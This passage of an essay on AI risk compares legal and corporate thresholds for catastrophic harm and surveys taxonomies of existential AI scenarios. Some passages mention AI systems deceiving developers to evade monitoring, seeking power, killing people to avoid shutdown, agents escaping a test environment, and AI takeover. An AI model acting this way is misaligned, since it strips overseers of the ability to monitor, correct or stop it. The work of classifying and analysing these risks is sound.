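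"Catastrophic" therefore covers very different events. An AI-assisted attack that killed 60 people would be catastrophic under California law but only "substantial" on the Delphi scale, two levels below the top. If the attack seriously injured 60 people and killed none, it could be "minor" on that scale. Grey and Segerie would treat either attack as a local harm.

Neither state's law has a separate existential level. The laws cover extinction in principle, since an AI system that killed everyone would pass the threshold of 50. They are less suited to existential catastrophes that happen slowly or without violence. The single-incident rule excludes the gradual build-up of smaller harms that Kasirzadeh describes, and permanent disempowerment might involve no mass casualties or property destruction.

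### Company frameworks and their two kinds of threshold

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, covers "severe harm", which means the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI says it set this threshold high so that the most severe risks would get attention in proportion to their size. It uses a different threshold for complying with the law.

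OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 to meet its legal obligations, instead includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. OpenAI acknowledges that its two documents may define catastrophic risk differently.

| Source | Term | People harmed | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York laws | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion |
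| OpenAI's governance framework | Systemic risk | More than 50 killed | $1 billion |
| OpenAI's preparedness framework | Severe harm | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| Delphi survey | Catastrophic harm | More than 1 million killed | At least $100 billion |
| Grey and Segerie | Catastrophic risk | About 10% of humanity affected | No figure |

Other companies have used similar thresholds. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of catastrophe. OpenAI's original framework, also from 2023, explicitly included existential risk in catastrophic risk but did not give it its own level.

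These numbers define which dangers a company's policy covers. Decisions about individual models depend mostly on thresholds for what a model can do. OpenAI's governance framework has three tiers for loss of control. A model reaches the highest tier if it outperforms the best human experts at most complex projects, works alone for long periods, and is stealthy enough that monitoring can't rule out its escape from human control. The definition of this tier doesn't include a number of deaths. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework likewise relies on "critical capability levels", which describe abilities that could lead to severe harm without adequate safeguards.

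Capability tiers let companies act before harm occurs. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model was the first to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. With suitable tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. Reaching that level triggered stronger safeguards.

A high capability tier covers lesser harms as well as existential ones, so it is not equivalent to an existential level. A model that can break into well-protected systems is in the same tier whether it might cause a costly blackout or help an AI take over the world. OpenAI also describes most of its loss-of-control tiers as exploratory.

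OpenAI's policy includes irreversibility in its test for which capabilities to track. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. A sudden disaster can therefore qualify even if society recovers from it. Requiring a danger to be measurable could make it harder for existential risks to qualify, because researchers can measure a model's hacking skill much more easily than its effect on the chance of extinction.

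OpenAI's thresholds may soon change. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that the company was preparing a new version of its Preparedness Framework.

### Systemic risk in Europe and existential risk in US law

In the EU AI Act, "systemic risk" covers risks from the most capable general-purpose models that could significantly affect the European market, including through harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of financial damage, and it is broad enough to include permanent disempowerment, which the American state laws could miss. But it also covers many harms from which society would recover, and the Act does not rank the harms it covers.

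The EU's Code of Practice explains how companies can comply with these rules. It lists effects that are difficult or impossible to reverse as one of several characteristics that can contribute to a systemic risk. As in OpenAI's test, irreversibility is a reason to take a risk seriously but does not move it to a higher level. Jackson and colleagues point out that the Code calls for companies to estimate and model systemic risks with "state of the art" methods but does not define those methods. Two companies could therefore reach very different conclusions about the same model.

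The International AI Safety Report 2026, which a large group of experts wrote for governments, also has no separate level for extinction. It classifies AI risks by cause rather than severity, dividing them into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and discusses loss of control as a malfunction.

US law distinguishes existential risk from global catastrophic risk. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which Congress passed in December 2022 as part of a defence bill, defines existential risk as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction. It defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that could significantly harm or set back human civilization worldwide. The Act's definition of existential risk is narrower than Bostrom's, since a permanent dictatorship with survivors would count as a global catastrophic risk instead.

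The separate definition has limited practical consequences. The Act requires federal agencies to assess both kinds of risk together, and does not set stricter rules for dangers that could cause extinction. It also calls for plans to provide for civilians after a catastrophe, which would help only if there were survivors.

### Why the legal thresholds are so low

One good reason for lawmakers to start at 50 people is that a risk of that size is easier to prove than a risk of extinction. A regulator can compare a possible attack that kills 50 people with industrial accidents and past terrorist attacks. To enforce a law that applied only to extinction, the regulator would have to show that a particular model created a foreseeable and material risk of ending humanity. The company could reply by citing the superforecasters' estimate for 2030, which is 200 times lower than the AI experts'.

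Testing is difficult even at New York's original threshold of 100 people. Writing about that threshold, the firm Burgher Gray asks how a developer can use a closed test environment to study harms that only appear at scale in the real world. Testing for extinction is far harder, because no safe test can reproduce the event.

Another reason to classify extinction separately is that courts often deter dangerous behaviour by making people pay for the harm they cause, and nobody would be left to sue after extinction. New York's RAISE Act instead penalises earlier failures, such as not publishing a safety framework, not following it, or not reporting an incident. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that an amendment cut these from $10 million and $30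 million. The new limits are small for the companies subject to the main duties, which have more than $500 million in annual revenue, so bad publicity and lost customers may matter more to them than the fine.

Low thresholds also allow governments to step in early. Under both state laws, developers must report certain incidents that are far less harmful than a catastrophe. Loss of control over a model counts if it injures even one person. If a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring, that counts even without an injury, provided it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. Developers generally have 15 days to report an incident in California and 72 hours in New York. If an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, both states require the developer to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.

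These rules suit the argument from irreversibility better than an extinction threshold would, because regulators hear about smaller failures first. But if regulators receive many reports about incidents that could never kill more than a few dozen people, they may have less time for the few that point to something much worse. OpenAI tried to avoid this problem by setting a high bar.

### Whether a further level would change anything

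A sceptic could accept that extinction is far worse than a million deaths and still see no use for a higher severity level. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the Delphi study, argues that most established risk-governance frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable and require action. Eighteen of the 24 risks meet that standard. If governments must act on those 18 anyway, giving some of them a higher label doesn't change whether governments have to act.

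The state laws also support the sceptic's view. A developer whose model might help someone kill 60 people has to publish a framework, assess the risk and explain its safeguards, and its duties would be the same if the model might help someone kill everyone. Adding the word "existential" to these laws would make no difference unless lawmakers also wrote new duties for that level.

This objection assumes that the same probability should trigger action at every level of severity, which is hard to defend. If a 10% chance of a million deaths is intolerable, it is because 100,000 expected deaths are too many. Extinction would cause the same number of expected deaths at a probability of about 0.0012%, or one in 82,000. A regulator that waited for a 10% chance of extinction would be accepting 820 million expected deaths, over 8,000 times the number it already considers too many.

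A separate level with a lower limit on probability could therefore change what a company has to do. The AI experts' estimate of 0.02% by 2030 would put the risk of extinction from AI at about 16 times the limit, while the superforecasters' estimate would put it at about one-twelfth of the limit. Regulators would need to decide whose estimate to use, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt all such estimates. If nobody can measure the probability, the limit might lead to years of argument and do little to improve safety.

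One alternative is to prohibit certain actions without calculating how likely they are to cause harm. Jackson and colleagues describe a tradition of "red lines" that draws on the treaties against chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel landmines, which forbid the weapons outright instead of asking states to manage the risk. A government could likewise forbid companies to train or release systems with certain abilities until they had shown how to control them. But landmines do not threaten humanity's existence, so governments can ban something without having an existential level. The level would mainly help a government explain why it was banning something that had not yet hurt anyone.

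A further level could also help governments set priorities. The survey's top level, "intolerable", covers 18 of the 24 risks, so it is little help in deciding which to work on first. Jackson and colleagues find that researchers have few systematic ways to compare the importance of different catastrophic scenarios. Separate figures for extinction, permanent loss of human control and recoverable disasters would show where experts disagreed, though they would not settle such comparisons.

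There is a strong case for separating these outcomes in surveys because it takes little extra work. But adding a sixth column could produce misleading answers. An expert who thinks the chance of extinction is 0.02% and works in whole percentage points has to enter either zero or 1%, which is 50 times too high. It would be better to ask a separate question and let people answer in odds, such as one in 5,000. Researchers would also need to ask about permanent disempowerment, which a question about extinction alone would miss.

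The case for adding a new level to laws depends on what that level would require. Companies could try one without any change to California's or New York's statute, because both already allow developers to use several tiers of threshold in their safety frameworks. A company could add a tier for models that might permanently remove human control, and commit to stopping development at that tier unless outside experts agreed that its safeguards were adequate. The tier would need its own description of the harm, because a threshold based only on a higher death toll would exclude a takeover that killed nobody.

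## How existential scenarios have been divided

A company that created a separate tier for existential harm would have to say which scenarios belong in it. Researchers have been dividing those scenarios for more than twenty years. Some sort them by the final state they lead to, and others by cause, by how advanced the AI is, or by several features at once.

### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

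In 2002 Bostrom divided existential risks into four classes. Three of them refer to posthumanity, a stage at which technology has given people abilities far beyond those of humans today.

- In a *bang*, intelligent life from Earth dies out in a fairly sudden disaster, by accident or on purpose. For example, someone asks a superintelligent AI to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the whole solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked.
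- In a *crunch*, human life continues but can never develop into posthumanity. A world government might halt technological progress and use AI surveillance to prevent any revolt.
- In a *shriek*, some form of posthumanity arrives, but it is an extremely narrow part of what was possible and desirable. The few people who control the first superintelligence might impose their own peculiar values on everyone else.
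- In a *whimper*, a posthuman civilization gradually and irreversibly loses almost everything people value. Competition between digital minds, for instance, might favour those that work without rest over those that enjoy anything.

Bostrom listed the bangs in rough order of probability and put badly programmed superintelligence fourth, behind the misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the shutdown of a computer simulation that we might be living in. Flawed superintelligence also appears among the shrieks. The same programming mistake could cause either a bang or a shriek, depending on what the AI did after taking over.

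By 2013 Bostrom was using plainer names and dividing the scenarios by technological maturity. In the table below, only the example of unconscious machines is Bostrom's.

| Class | Subclass | What happens | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | | Humanity dies out before reaching maturity | A superintelligence kills everyone |
| Permanent stagnation | Unrecovered collapse | Civilization loses much of its technology and never regains it | Automated supply systems fail worldwide, and nobody can rebuild them |
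| | Plateauing | Progress levels off far below maturity | A regime uses AI to suppress research forever |
| | Recurrent collapse | Civilization keeps collapsing and recovering | Each recovery ends in another war between automated armies |
| Flawed realisation | Unconsummated realisation | Humanity reaches maturity but achieves little of value with it | Machines without consciousness replace people |
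| | Ephemeral realisation | Humanity reaches maturity and does well at first, but in a way that cannot last | Competing AI systems create great wealth, then squeeze out everything people care about |
| Subsequent ruination | | Humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later loses them for good | A well-run civilization hands power to a new AI system that ruins it |

The 2013 version no longer requires extinction to be sudden. If AI companies slowly took over the world's farmland and the last people died two centuries later, the newer scheme would classify this as human extinction, though it would hardly count as a "bang" under the 2002 scheme. The four names from 2002 are now mostly of historical interest.

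### Ord's three endpoints

*The precipice* (Ord, 2020) sorts existential catastrophes by the kind of future they make permanent. Extinction leaves a world without humans, and unrecoverable collapse leaves a world without civilization. In an unrecoverable dystopia, civilization survives in a terrible form "with little or no value".

In an interview with the writer Andy Fitch, Ord illustrated collapse with a disaster that ruins the environment and reduces people to foraging forever, and dystopia with a totalitarian regime that enslaves the world. AI could cause extinction if a hostile superintelligence killed everyone, collapse if a war between automated armies left only foragers, and dystopia if AI surveillance made a regime impossible to overthrow.

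Ord also divides dystopias by how many of the people living in them want them, as the EA Forum's entry on the subject explains. An *undesired* dystopia is one that nobody wants, which might arise if competition forced every company and government to automate until people had no say. An *enforced* dystopia is one that some people want, such as rule by a dictator with a loyal robot army. A *desired* dystopia is one that most or all people want. They might gladly replace themselves with machines that they wrongly believed to be conscious.

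This last division affects how people could escape. Jedlička expects people who feel threatened by AI to organise against it, which might help against the dictator. Such organising wouldn't help in a desired dystopia, because hardly anyone there would see a reason to resist.

Ord's scheme is simpler than Bostrom's because it doesn't depend on technological maturity. Suppose a permanent AI-backed tyranny takes over the world. Bostrom would call it permanent stagnation if it stopped technological progress before maturity, and flawed realisation if it reached maturity. Ord would call it an unrecoverable dystopia in both cases.

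### Survival, capacity and control

In October 2026, Sienicki and Sienicki named three endpoints: human extinction, irreversible civilizational collapse and permanent disempowerment. The first is the permanent loss of survival, the second of the capacity to sustain a civilization, and the third of control.

They define extinction strictly, as the death of every living member of *Homo sapiens*, so humanity would not yet be extinct if a few people survived but could not have children. An irreversible collapse is the permanent loss of the capacity for a viable civilization. An AI-run war might cause this while leaving many people alive. A civilization could count as recovered even if it did not look like today's. Permanent disempowerment could happen without any disaster, through the gradual handover to AI that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

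Splitting the endpoints in this way makes it harder to overlook the quiet route. Sienicki and Sienicki separate existential outcomes that follow a civilization-scale catastrophe from those that don't:

P(existential) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q) + P(existential without catastrophe)

Q is the chance of avoiding all three endpoints after a catastrophe. Suppose AI has a 10% chance of causing such a catastrophe, Q is 90%, and there is a 2% chance of disempowerment without one. The total risk is 1% + 2%, or 3%. Better disaster recovery that raised Q to 95% would reduce the total to 2.5%, but even perfect recovery would leave the 2% chance of disempowerment without a catastrophe.

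Dividing scenarios by endpoint is most useful for showing what would be lost, and so what people would need to protect. A well-stocked refuge could prevent extinction, and stored seeds, tools and technical manuals could help survivors rebuild after a collapse. Neither would help people who were healthy and comfortable but had lost control of AI. They would need working institutions that could still overrule it.

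### Where astronomical suffering fits

Risks of astronomical suffering, or "s-risks", are risks of futures with vastly more suffering than all of history so far. Grey and Segerie treat them as a special class of existential risk. Most of their examples involve artificial minds that can suffer. Trillions of such minds might work under terrible conditions because that was the most efficient way to get a job done. Researchers running detailed simulations of evolution might also create millions of suffering creatures without realising it.

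The endpoint schemes classify these futures differently. Bostrom's 2002 shrieks include a takeover by a human mind that has been uploaded to a computer and greatly enhanced. Bostrom wrote that a world built around one selfish upload's preferences could be "worse than worthless". In Ord's scheme, a world of permanent mass suffering would be an unrecoverable dystopia, but it might not meet any of Sienicki and Sienicki's three endpoints, because people could survive, prosper and stay in control while running computers full of miserable minds.

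Some futures with astronomical suffering might not be existential catastrophes. The suffering could end, as in Greaves's example of the sadist whose victims leave no descendants. It could also exist alongside far more happiness, so someone who judged the future by its total wellbeing might still think it was good. Calling these risks a subclass of existential risk is accurate only when the suffering would destroy most of the future's value.

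Some people consider such futures worse than extinction because extinction leaves nobody to suffer. If a good future has a value of 100 and extinction a value of 0, a future with as much net misery as the good one has net happiness has a value of −100. By Greaves's formula, the loss is then (100 − (−100)) / (100 − 0), or 200% of the loss from extinction. If suffering counts three times as much as happiness, the same kind of future might be worth −300, and the loss would be 400%.

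Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone allow for this possibility in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of research on AI and global catastrophic risk. They describe the field's concern as risks "comparable to or greater than human extinction".

There is a good case for giving futures filled with suffering their own class. If extinction is worth 0, a drab dystopia might be worth 5 and a hellish one −100. Both are dystopias, but extinction would be worse than the first and better than the second. Extinction and hellish futures also call for different precautions. A policy that only made humanity more likely to survive would reduce the risk of extinction without improving life in the future that followed. It could even make a hellish future more likely, because a civilization has to survive to fill the world with suffering minds.

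The main reason for doubt is that nobody knows whether digital minds can suffer. Grey and Segerie acknowledge that their scenarios may seem like science fiction, but say that some researchers think they are worth considering because the stakes would be very high and the outcome irreversible.

Grey and Segerie also describe "ikigai risks", named after the Japanese word for a purpose in life. In these scenarios, people are safe and well off but have lost their sense of purpose because AI does everything better. Whether this is existential depends on how much of a good future's value comes from people doing things that matter.

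### Sorting by cause

Endpoints don't show who could have prevented a catastrophe. Schemes based on cause do this better, and policymakers use them more.

Grey and Segerie name three causes. *Misuse* means that people deliberately use AI to do harm, for example by designing a deadly pathogen, and the AI may work as its makers intended. *Misalignment* means that an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend. It might behave well during training and reveal other priorities once it is powerful enough to resist correction. *Systemic risks* arise when AI becomes part of economies and governments and causes harm that nobody planned, for example by fixing today's values in place before people can improve them.

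This division is in current use, and the International AI Safety Report 2026 has almost the same three headings.

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, have four categories:

- *Malicious use* is intentional harm. Their real example of the motive is Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people, in the hope of bringing about the end of the world. AI could give such a group a far deadlier weapon.
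- An *AI race* is a structural cause, in which competition pushes companies and countries to take risks that none of them wants. Rival armies might hand decisions to AI, and an accident could then grow into a war before anyone had time to step in.
- *Organizational risks* are accidents at the organisations that build or use AI. A developer with poor security might leak a dangerous system or let someone steal it.
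- *Rogue AIs* are a cause inside the technology itself. An AI system might seek power because power helps with almost any goal, and deceive the people overseeing it.

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest different remedies for each category. They suggest restricting access to the most dangerous models to prevent malicious use, and international coordination to slow an AI race. For organizational risks they want outside audits and better information security, and for rogue AIs they want more research on keeping AI under control.

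The two schemes differ on what counts as a cause. Grey and Segerie treat competition and accidents as "risk amplifiers", which make every kind of risk more likely. Hendrycks and colleagues give each its own category. Separate categories make more sense for a government that could negotiate a treaty or require audits, because those measures then have an obvious place in the scheme.

The 2023 categories are also still in use. Sienicki and Sienicki cite them and name four very similar pathways: harmful human use, competitive deployment, organizational failure and autonomous misalignment.

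### Critch and Russell's six types

Critch and Russell sort risks by asking who is accountable. They borrowed the method from safety engineers, who use branching diagrams to check that they have considered every way a machine could fail. Their diagram asks up to five yes-or-no questions about the AI's creators:

1. Is there a unified group that is primarily accountable for the technology?
2. Did its creators expect a major impact on society?
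3. Did they expect a substantial risk to society?
4. Did they intend the AI to harm anyone?
5. Were they mainly acting for a state?

The first "no" decides the type, and five answers of "yes" lead to the last one.

| Type | Who is accountable | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion of responsibility | No single group | Automated companies trade with one another and use up what people need to live |
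| Bigger than expected | Creators who expected little impact | A free advice chatbot spreads to over half of people in their twenties, and groups of friends quit their jobs together |
| Worse than expected | Creators who expected a large and safe impact | An email assistant learns that users rate it more highly when it makes them anxious |
| Willful indifference | Creators who foresaw harm and went ahead | A company keeps a profitable system that gains users by causing them problems |
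| Criminal weaponization | Creators outside government who meant harm | Criminals adapt delivery drones to carry explosives |
| State weaponization | A state that meant harm | Armed drones carry out mass killings |

Each question has only two answers, so every possible case fits into a category. Critch and Russell point out that covering every case is not enough to make a classification useful. Sorting disasters by whether they happened on a prime-numbered day of the month would also do this but would help nobody. They defend their own questions by arguing that accountability shows where to look for new dangers and which policies might work.

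Critch and Russell's first type improved on an earlier classification by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. In 2015 he had sorted dangerous AI by whether the problem arose before or after deployment and whether its cause was external or internal. Critch and Russell objected that this assumed a single intention behind each system, so it could miss disasters caused by many systems with different makers.

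The six types work less well as a division of existential risk. Apart from the one about automated companies, most of the stories describe harm that society could recover from, such as a wave of anxious emails.

Critch later helped write a scheme that covers only the worst cases. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, consider events that kill all or almost all humans, and ask who, if anyone, intended to kill. They distinguish five possibilities:

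- *No one* intends it. Robots come to dominate the economy and politics, solar panels replace farmland, and most people starve.
- *States* intend it. Countries program their drones to retaliate automatically, and one border violation escalates into a world war.
- *Institutions* intend it. A robotics company at war with governments releases a deadly pathogen after vaccinating its own staff.
- *Individuals* intend it. People who have practised atrocities in simulated worlds decide to carry one out with the help of AI.
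- *AI* intends it. A system might kill people to stop them from switching it off.

An intention to kill some people is enough, even if nobody wanted the rest to die. The scheme leaves out falling birth rates, and it can't classify permanent disempowerment, because everyone might survive it.

Researchers still consult the 2023 lists. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of published risks, includes Critch and Russell's taxonomy among its sources. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) cites both that taxonomy and Hendrycks and colleagues' list in arguing that AI poses several independent catastrophic risks. For example, a country that won the race to AGI and solved misalignment would still have to worry about people using its obedient AI to dominate the world.

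### Sorting by stage and by agency

In *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Turchin and Denkenberger sorted catastrophes in one large table by how powerful the AI would be at the time and whose actions would cause the catastrophe. They included only human extinction and the end of civilization, and set aside astronomical suffering and other existential risks.

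They distinguished three stages of AI:

- *Narrow AI* is good at particular tasks but cannot improve itself. A computer virus with some AI abilities might take over dangerous machines around the world.
- *Young AI* is somewhat more capable than most humans, can improve itself, and still has to struggle for its own survival. It might cause a disaster in order to escape from its creators.
- *Mature AI* has taken over the world. The standard example is a "paperclip maximizer", a superintelligence that pursues a pointless goal such as making as many paperclips as possible.

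Their other axis has five kinds of agency:

- *Human agency* covers mistakes, terrorism and reckless risk-taking. An officer might give a robotic army the wrong command.
- *AI agency* covers faults in a system that acts for itself. A ruling AI might simply stop working after people had come to depend on it.
- *A bad relationship between humans and AI* is a mismatch between what people want and what AI does. An AI told to maximise happiness might cover the universe with smiley faces.
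- *Many agents* can cause a disaster together that none of them would choose. Two powerful AIs might enter a cold war.
- *No agency* includes an AI that only answers questions but gives disastrous advice. It also includes a catastrophe of another kind that AI could have prevented if anyone had built it.

The stage suggests how long people have to prepare, and the kind of agency suggests whom to watch or regulate. In the table, every example of simple human error, terrorism or risk-taking is in the narrow AI stage. If this placement is right, rules for programmers and companies are needed early, because later disasters will depend increasingly on what AI does.

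The scheme has aged more than the others. It relied on a survey that gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2061, which now looks very late. Its stages also assume that AI will stay narrow until it starts to improve itself, and will then fight its creators. The agents that broke out of OpenAI's test environment in 2026 don't fit this sequence well, because they were much more general than narrow AI and had no plan to rebel. The 2018 table is best read as history, although its basic point still holds: a safeguard that works on a weak system may fail on a stronger one.

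### Several dimensions at once

In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Ze Shen Chin describes each risk by seven features instead of assigning it to one class:

- *Intent* is whether anyone means to cause harm.
- *Competency* is whether the AI succeeds at something people don't want or fails at something they do.
- *Entity* is whether humans, AI or both cause the harm.
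- *Polarity* is whether one agent causes it or many do together.
- *Linearity* is whether the harm follows a direct path or depends on feedback and cascading failures.
- *Reach* is whether the harm stays with those directly involved or spreads to others.
- *Order* is whether the harm is a direct effect or a consequence of an earlier one, such as political breakdown after mass unemployment.

Chin applies these to six risks. The table shows four of the seven features.

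| Risk | Example | Intent | Entity | Polarity | Linearity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | An attacker uses AI to design a pathogen | Intentional | Humans | Single agent | Linear |
| Cyber offence | AI-assisted hackers disable critical infrastructure | Intentional | Variable | Single agent | Linear |
| Sudden loss of control | A superintelligence builds weapons and kills everyone | Variable | AI | Single agent | Linear |
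| Gradual loss of control | AI replaces workers until people lose their independence | Unintentional | Variable | Many agents | Non-linear |
| Environmental risk | Data centres increase carbon emissions | Unintentional | Variable | Variable | Linear |
| Geopolitical risk | A race to develop AI leads to war | Unintentional | Variable | Variable | Non-linear |

This method is useful because it shows where scenarios that look very different share a weak point. In each of the first three risks, a single agent uses a dangerous ability fairly directly, so testing models for dangerous abilities before release could help against all three. Checking customers' identities could help against weapons and hacking, because both involve people who mean harm.

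Those tests would help much less with gradual loss of control or an international race, where every model might work as intended. For non-linear risks, Chin recommends methods that examine a whole system, including one engineers use to trace accidents to unsafe interactions between parts that have not failed. The risks described by Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis would need the same kind of analysis.

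Chin admits the choice of dimensions is subjective, and so are some of the scores. In the detailed discussion, gradual loss of control is "variable" in both competency and order, but the summary table lists it as competent and first-order. Chin classifies the reach of biological weapons as "internalized", meaning the harm mostly affects those directly involved. That is hard to accept for a pandemic, since most of its victims would have had nothing to do with the attack.

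None of the seven dimensions measures severity or recoverability, which is a bigger limitation for classifying existential risk. A pathogen that killed five million people would score the same as one that killed everyone. Chin cites an earlier framework that includes reversibility, and adding reversibility as an eighth dimension would at least separate those two cases.

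## Why one document struggles to divide existential scenarios

The schemes for dividing existential scenarios are easiest to apply to short ones, such as a hostile superintelligence killing everyone. Longer scenarios can fit several classes of the same scheme.

Suppose a government uses AI to predict dissent and run its police and army. It arrests its opponents in a single week, and within a year its automated forces compel every other country to submit. The rulers expect to stay in power forever. Over the next thirty years they hand more decisions to the AI system, until it stops following their orders and nobody can make it obey. Twenty years later, the system manages farms and power grids so badly that both fail in one winter. About 100 million people survive as subsistence farmers, and their descendants never rebuild.

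### One story in several classes

| Stage | Endpoint, if the story stopped there | Main cause | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government takes over the world | Unrecoverable dystopia | Misuse | Sudden |
| The rulers lose control of the AI system | Permanent disempowerment | Misalignment | Gradual |
| Farms and power grids fail | Irreversible collapse | Systemic | Sudden |

Anyone sorting this story by endpoint has to decide when it ends. Its final state is a collapse, but the survivors have also lost any influence over where civilization goes, so it arguably counts as permanent disempowerment too. If a later famine killed the last farmers, it would also count as extinction. The dictatorship lasted only thirty years, so it is not part of the final state. On Greaves's definition, the takeover could still have been an existential catastrophe when it happened, if the regime then looked almost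 certain to last.

All three of Grey and Segerie's causes appear in the story. They write that most real AI risks will combine several causes, and give the example of misuse that leads to misalignment by corrupting a system's training. Someone who wants to prevent coups will probably file the story under misuse, because it began that way. Someone who protects food supplies may prefer systemic risk. Both choices are reasonable, but the same story could then count as misuse in one document and systemic risk in another.

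How quickly this scenario unfolds depends on when you start timing it. The takeover lasted a year and the final failure one winter, but about fifty years separate them. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* distinguishes sudden from gradual loss of control, but that doesn't settle how to classify this scenario, because a gradual loss of control follows a sudden seizure of power and leads to a sudden collapse.

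Some classes also include both existential and recoverable outcomes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as a situation where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". If the rulers had shut the system down with terrible losses and humanity had then recovered, the story would still count as loss of control, but it would not be existential.

It can even be hard to say which catastrophes are AI catastrophes. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, experts also estimated the chance that, by 2100, a catastrophe from any cause would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median was 15%, compared with 10% for AI-related catastrophes. Some forecasters argued that AI was becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that they could hardly imagine one without it. Others thought that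 the main dangers unrelated to AI would remain substantial. If a drought had started the crop failures in the story and the AI system had made them worse, these two groups might well disagree about whether to count the result as an AI catastrophe.

### Why the probabilities cannot be added

Suppose an expert gives a 3% chance of extinction, a 2% chance of irreversible collapse and a 6% chance of permanent disempowerment, all from AI and all by 2100. The total chance of an existential catastrophe is 11% only if no future involves more than one of these outcomes. If every extinction and collapse also involves permanent disempowerment, the total is 6%. A reader cannot tell from the three figures alone where between 6% and 11% the total lies.

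To find it, the expert has to estimate the overlaps. With E for extinction, C for collapse and D for disempowerment, the total is:

P(E or C or D) = P(E) + P(C) + P(D) − P(E and C) − P(E and D) − P(C and D) + P(E and C and D)

Suppose that 2 of the 3 percentage points for extinction and 1 of the 2 points for collapse also involve disempowerment, and that extinction and collapse never overlap. The total is then 11% − 3%, or 8%.

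Treating the three endpoints as independent would make these extra estimates unnecessary. The chance of avoiding all three would be 0.97 × 0.98 × 0.94, or about 89.4%, which leaves a total risk of 10.6%. Sienicki and Sienicki warn against this calculation because the endpoints can share causes. A government that has lost control of its AI system is probably at greater risk of collapse. They add that estimates can't be combined directly if they cover different periods or define the endpoints differently, so one expert's figure for extinction by 2050 should not be added to another's figure for disempowerment by 2100.

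A document can avoid the problem by making its classes exclusive. It could count extinction, then collapse without extinction, then disempowerment without either. In the 8% example, these have probabilities of 3%, 2% and 3%, which add up to 8%. But the figure for disempowerment falls from 6% to 3%, even though the expert thinks it is as likely as before. A reader who missed the definition might conclude that work to prevent disempowerment matters half as much.

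### How detail misleads

Each step added to a story makes the whole story less probable. Suppose the takeover has a 5% chance of happening, the rulers then have a 20% chance of losing control, and a collapse has a 30% chance of following. The chance of both the takeover and the loss of control is 1%, and the chance of all three events is 0.3%.

People often judge two events together to be more probable than one of them alone, a mistake that Tversky and Kahneman (1983) called the conjunction fallacy in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*. In 1982, they questioned 115 people, mostly professional analysts, at a forecasting conference. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would suspend relations.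 The geometric mean, which keeps a few large answers from dominating, was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. The second estimate was more than three times the first, although the combination cannot be more probable than the suspension alone.

The online essay *Conjunction Fallacy* rejects the objection that the first group took "suspension" to mean a suspension without an invasion, since each group saw only one of the statements and the first had no reason to read it that way. A better objection is that the invasion gave the second group a plausible reason for a suspension, which the first group may not have thought of. Detail can remind people of a real danger as well as mislead them. But a forecaster who writes a vivid account of the AI dictatorship should still expect readers to find it more likely than a bare statement that AI might cause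 a collapse.

Splitting a class into subclasses also raises people's estimates of its probability, even without a story. *Support Theory* (1994), by Tversky and the psychologist Derek Koehler, proposes that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. A more detailed description brings more possibilities to mind, so people give it a higher probability.

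Tversky and Koehler tested this by asking Stanford students how likely it was that a randomly chosen American death had various causes. The mean estimate for natural causes was 58%. When the students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the three means added up to 73%. For unnatural causes, the estimate rose from 32% to 53% when they judged accidents, homicide and other unnatural causes separately.

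More than nine in ten American deaths are natural, so the longer list made the estimate for natural causes more accurate and the estimate for unnatural causes less accurate. Splitting a category raised its total whether the original estimate was too low or too high. If splitting raised estimates of existential risk by the same proportion as it did for natural deaths, a 5% estimate would become 6.3%, with no new evidence about AI. A survey with twenty subclasses might raise the estimate much more.

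Both effects shrink when people think about frequencies. Instead of asking for a percentage, a survey could ask in how many of 1,000 possible futures AI causes an irreversible collapse. That should help, although 1,000 possible futures are harder to picture than 1,000 actual deaths.

### Each step needs its own evidence

Sienicki and Sienicki argue that every step between a first failure and a permanent loss needs separate support, because evidence for one step does not automatically support the next. The story of the AI dictatorship needs at least five arguments:

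- *One government can use AI to rule the world.* Past dictatorships show how surveillance helps a regime at home, but none of them ruled every country.
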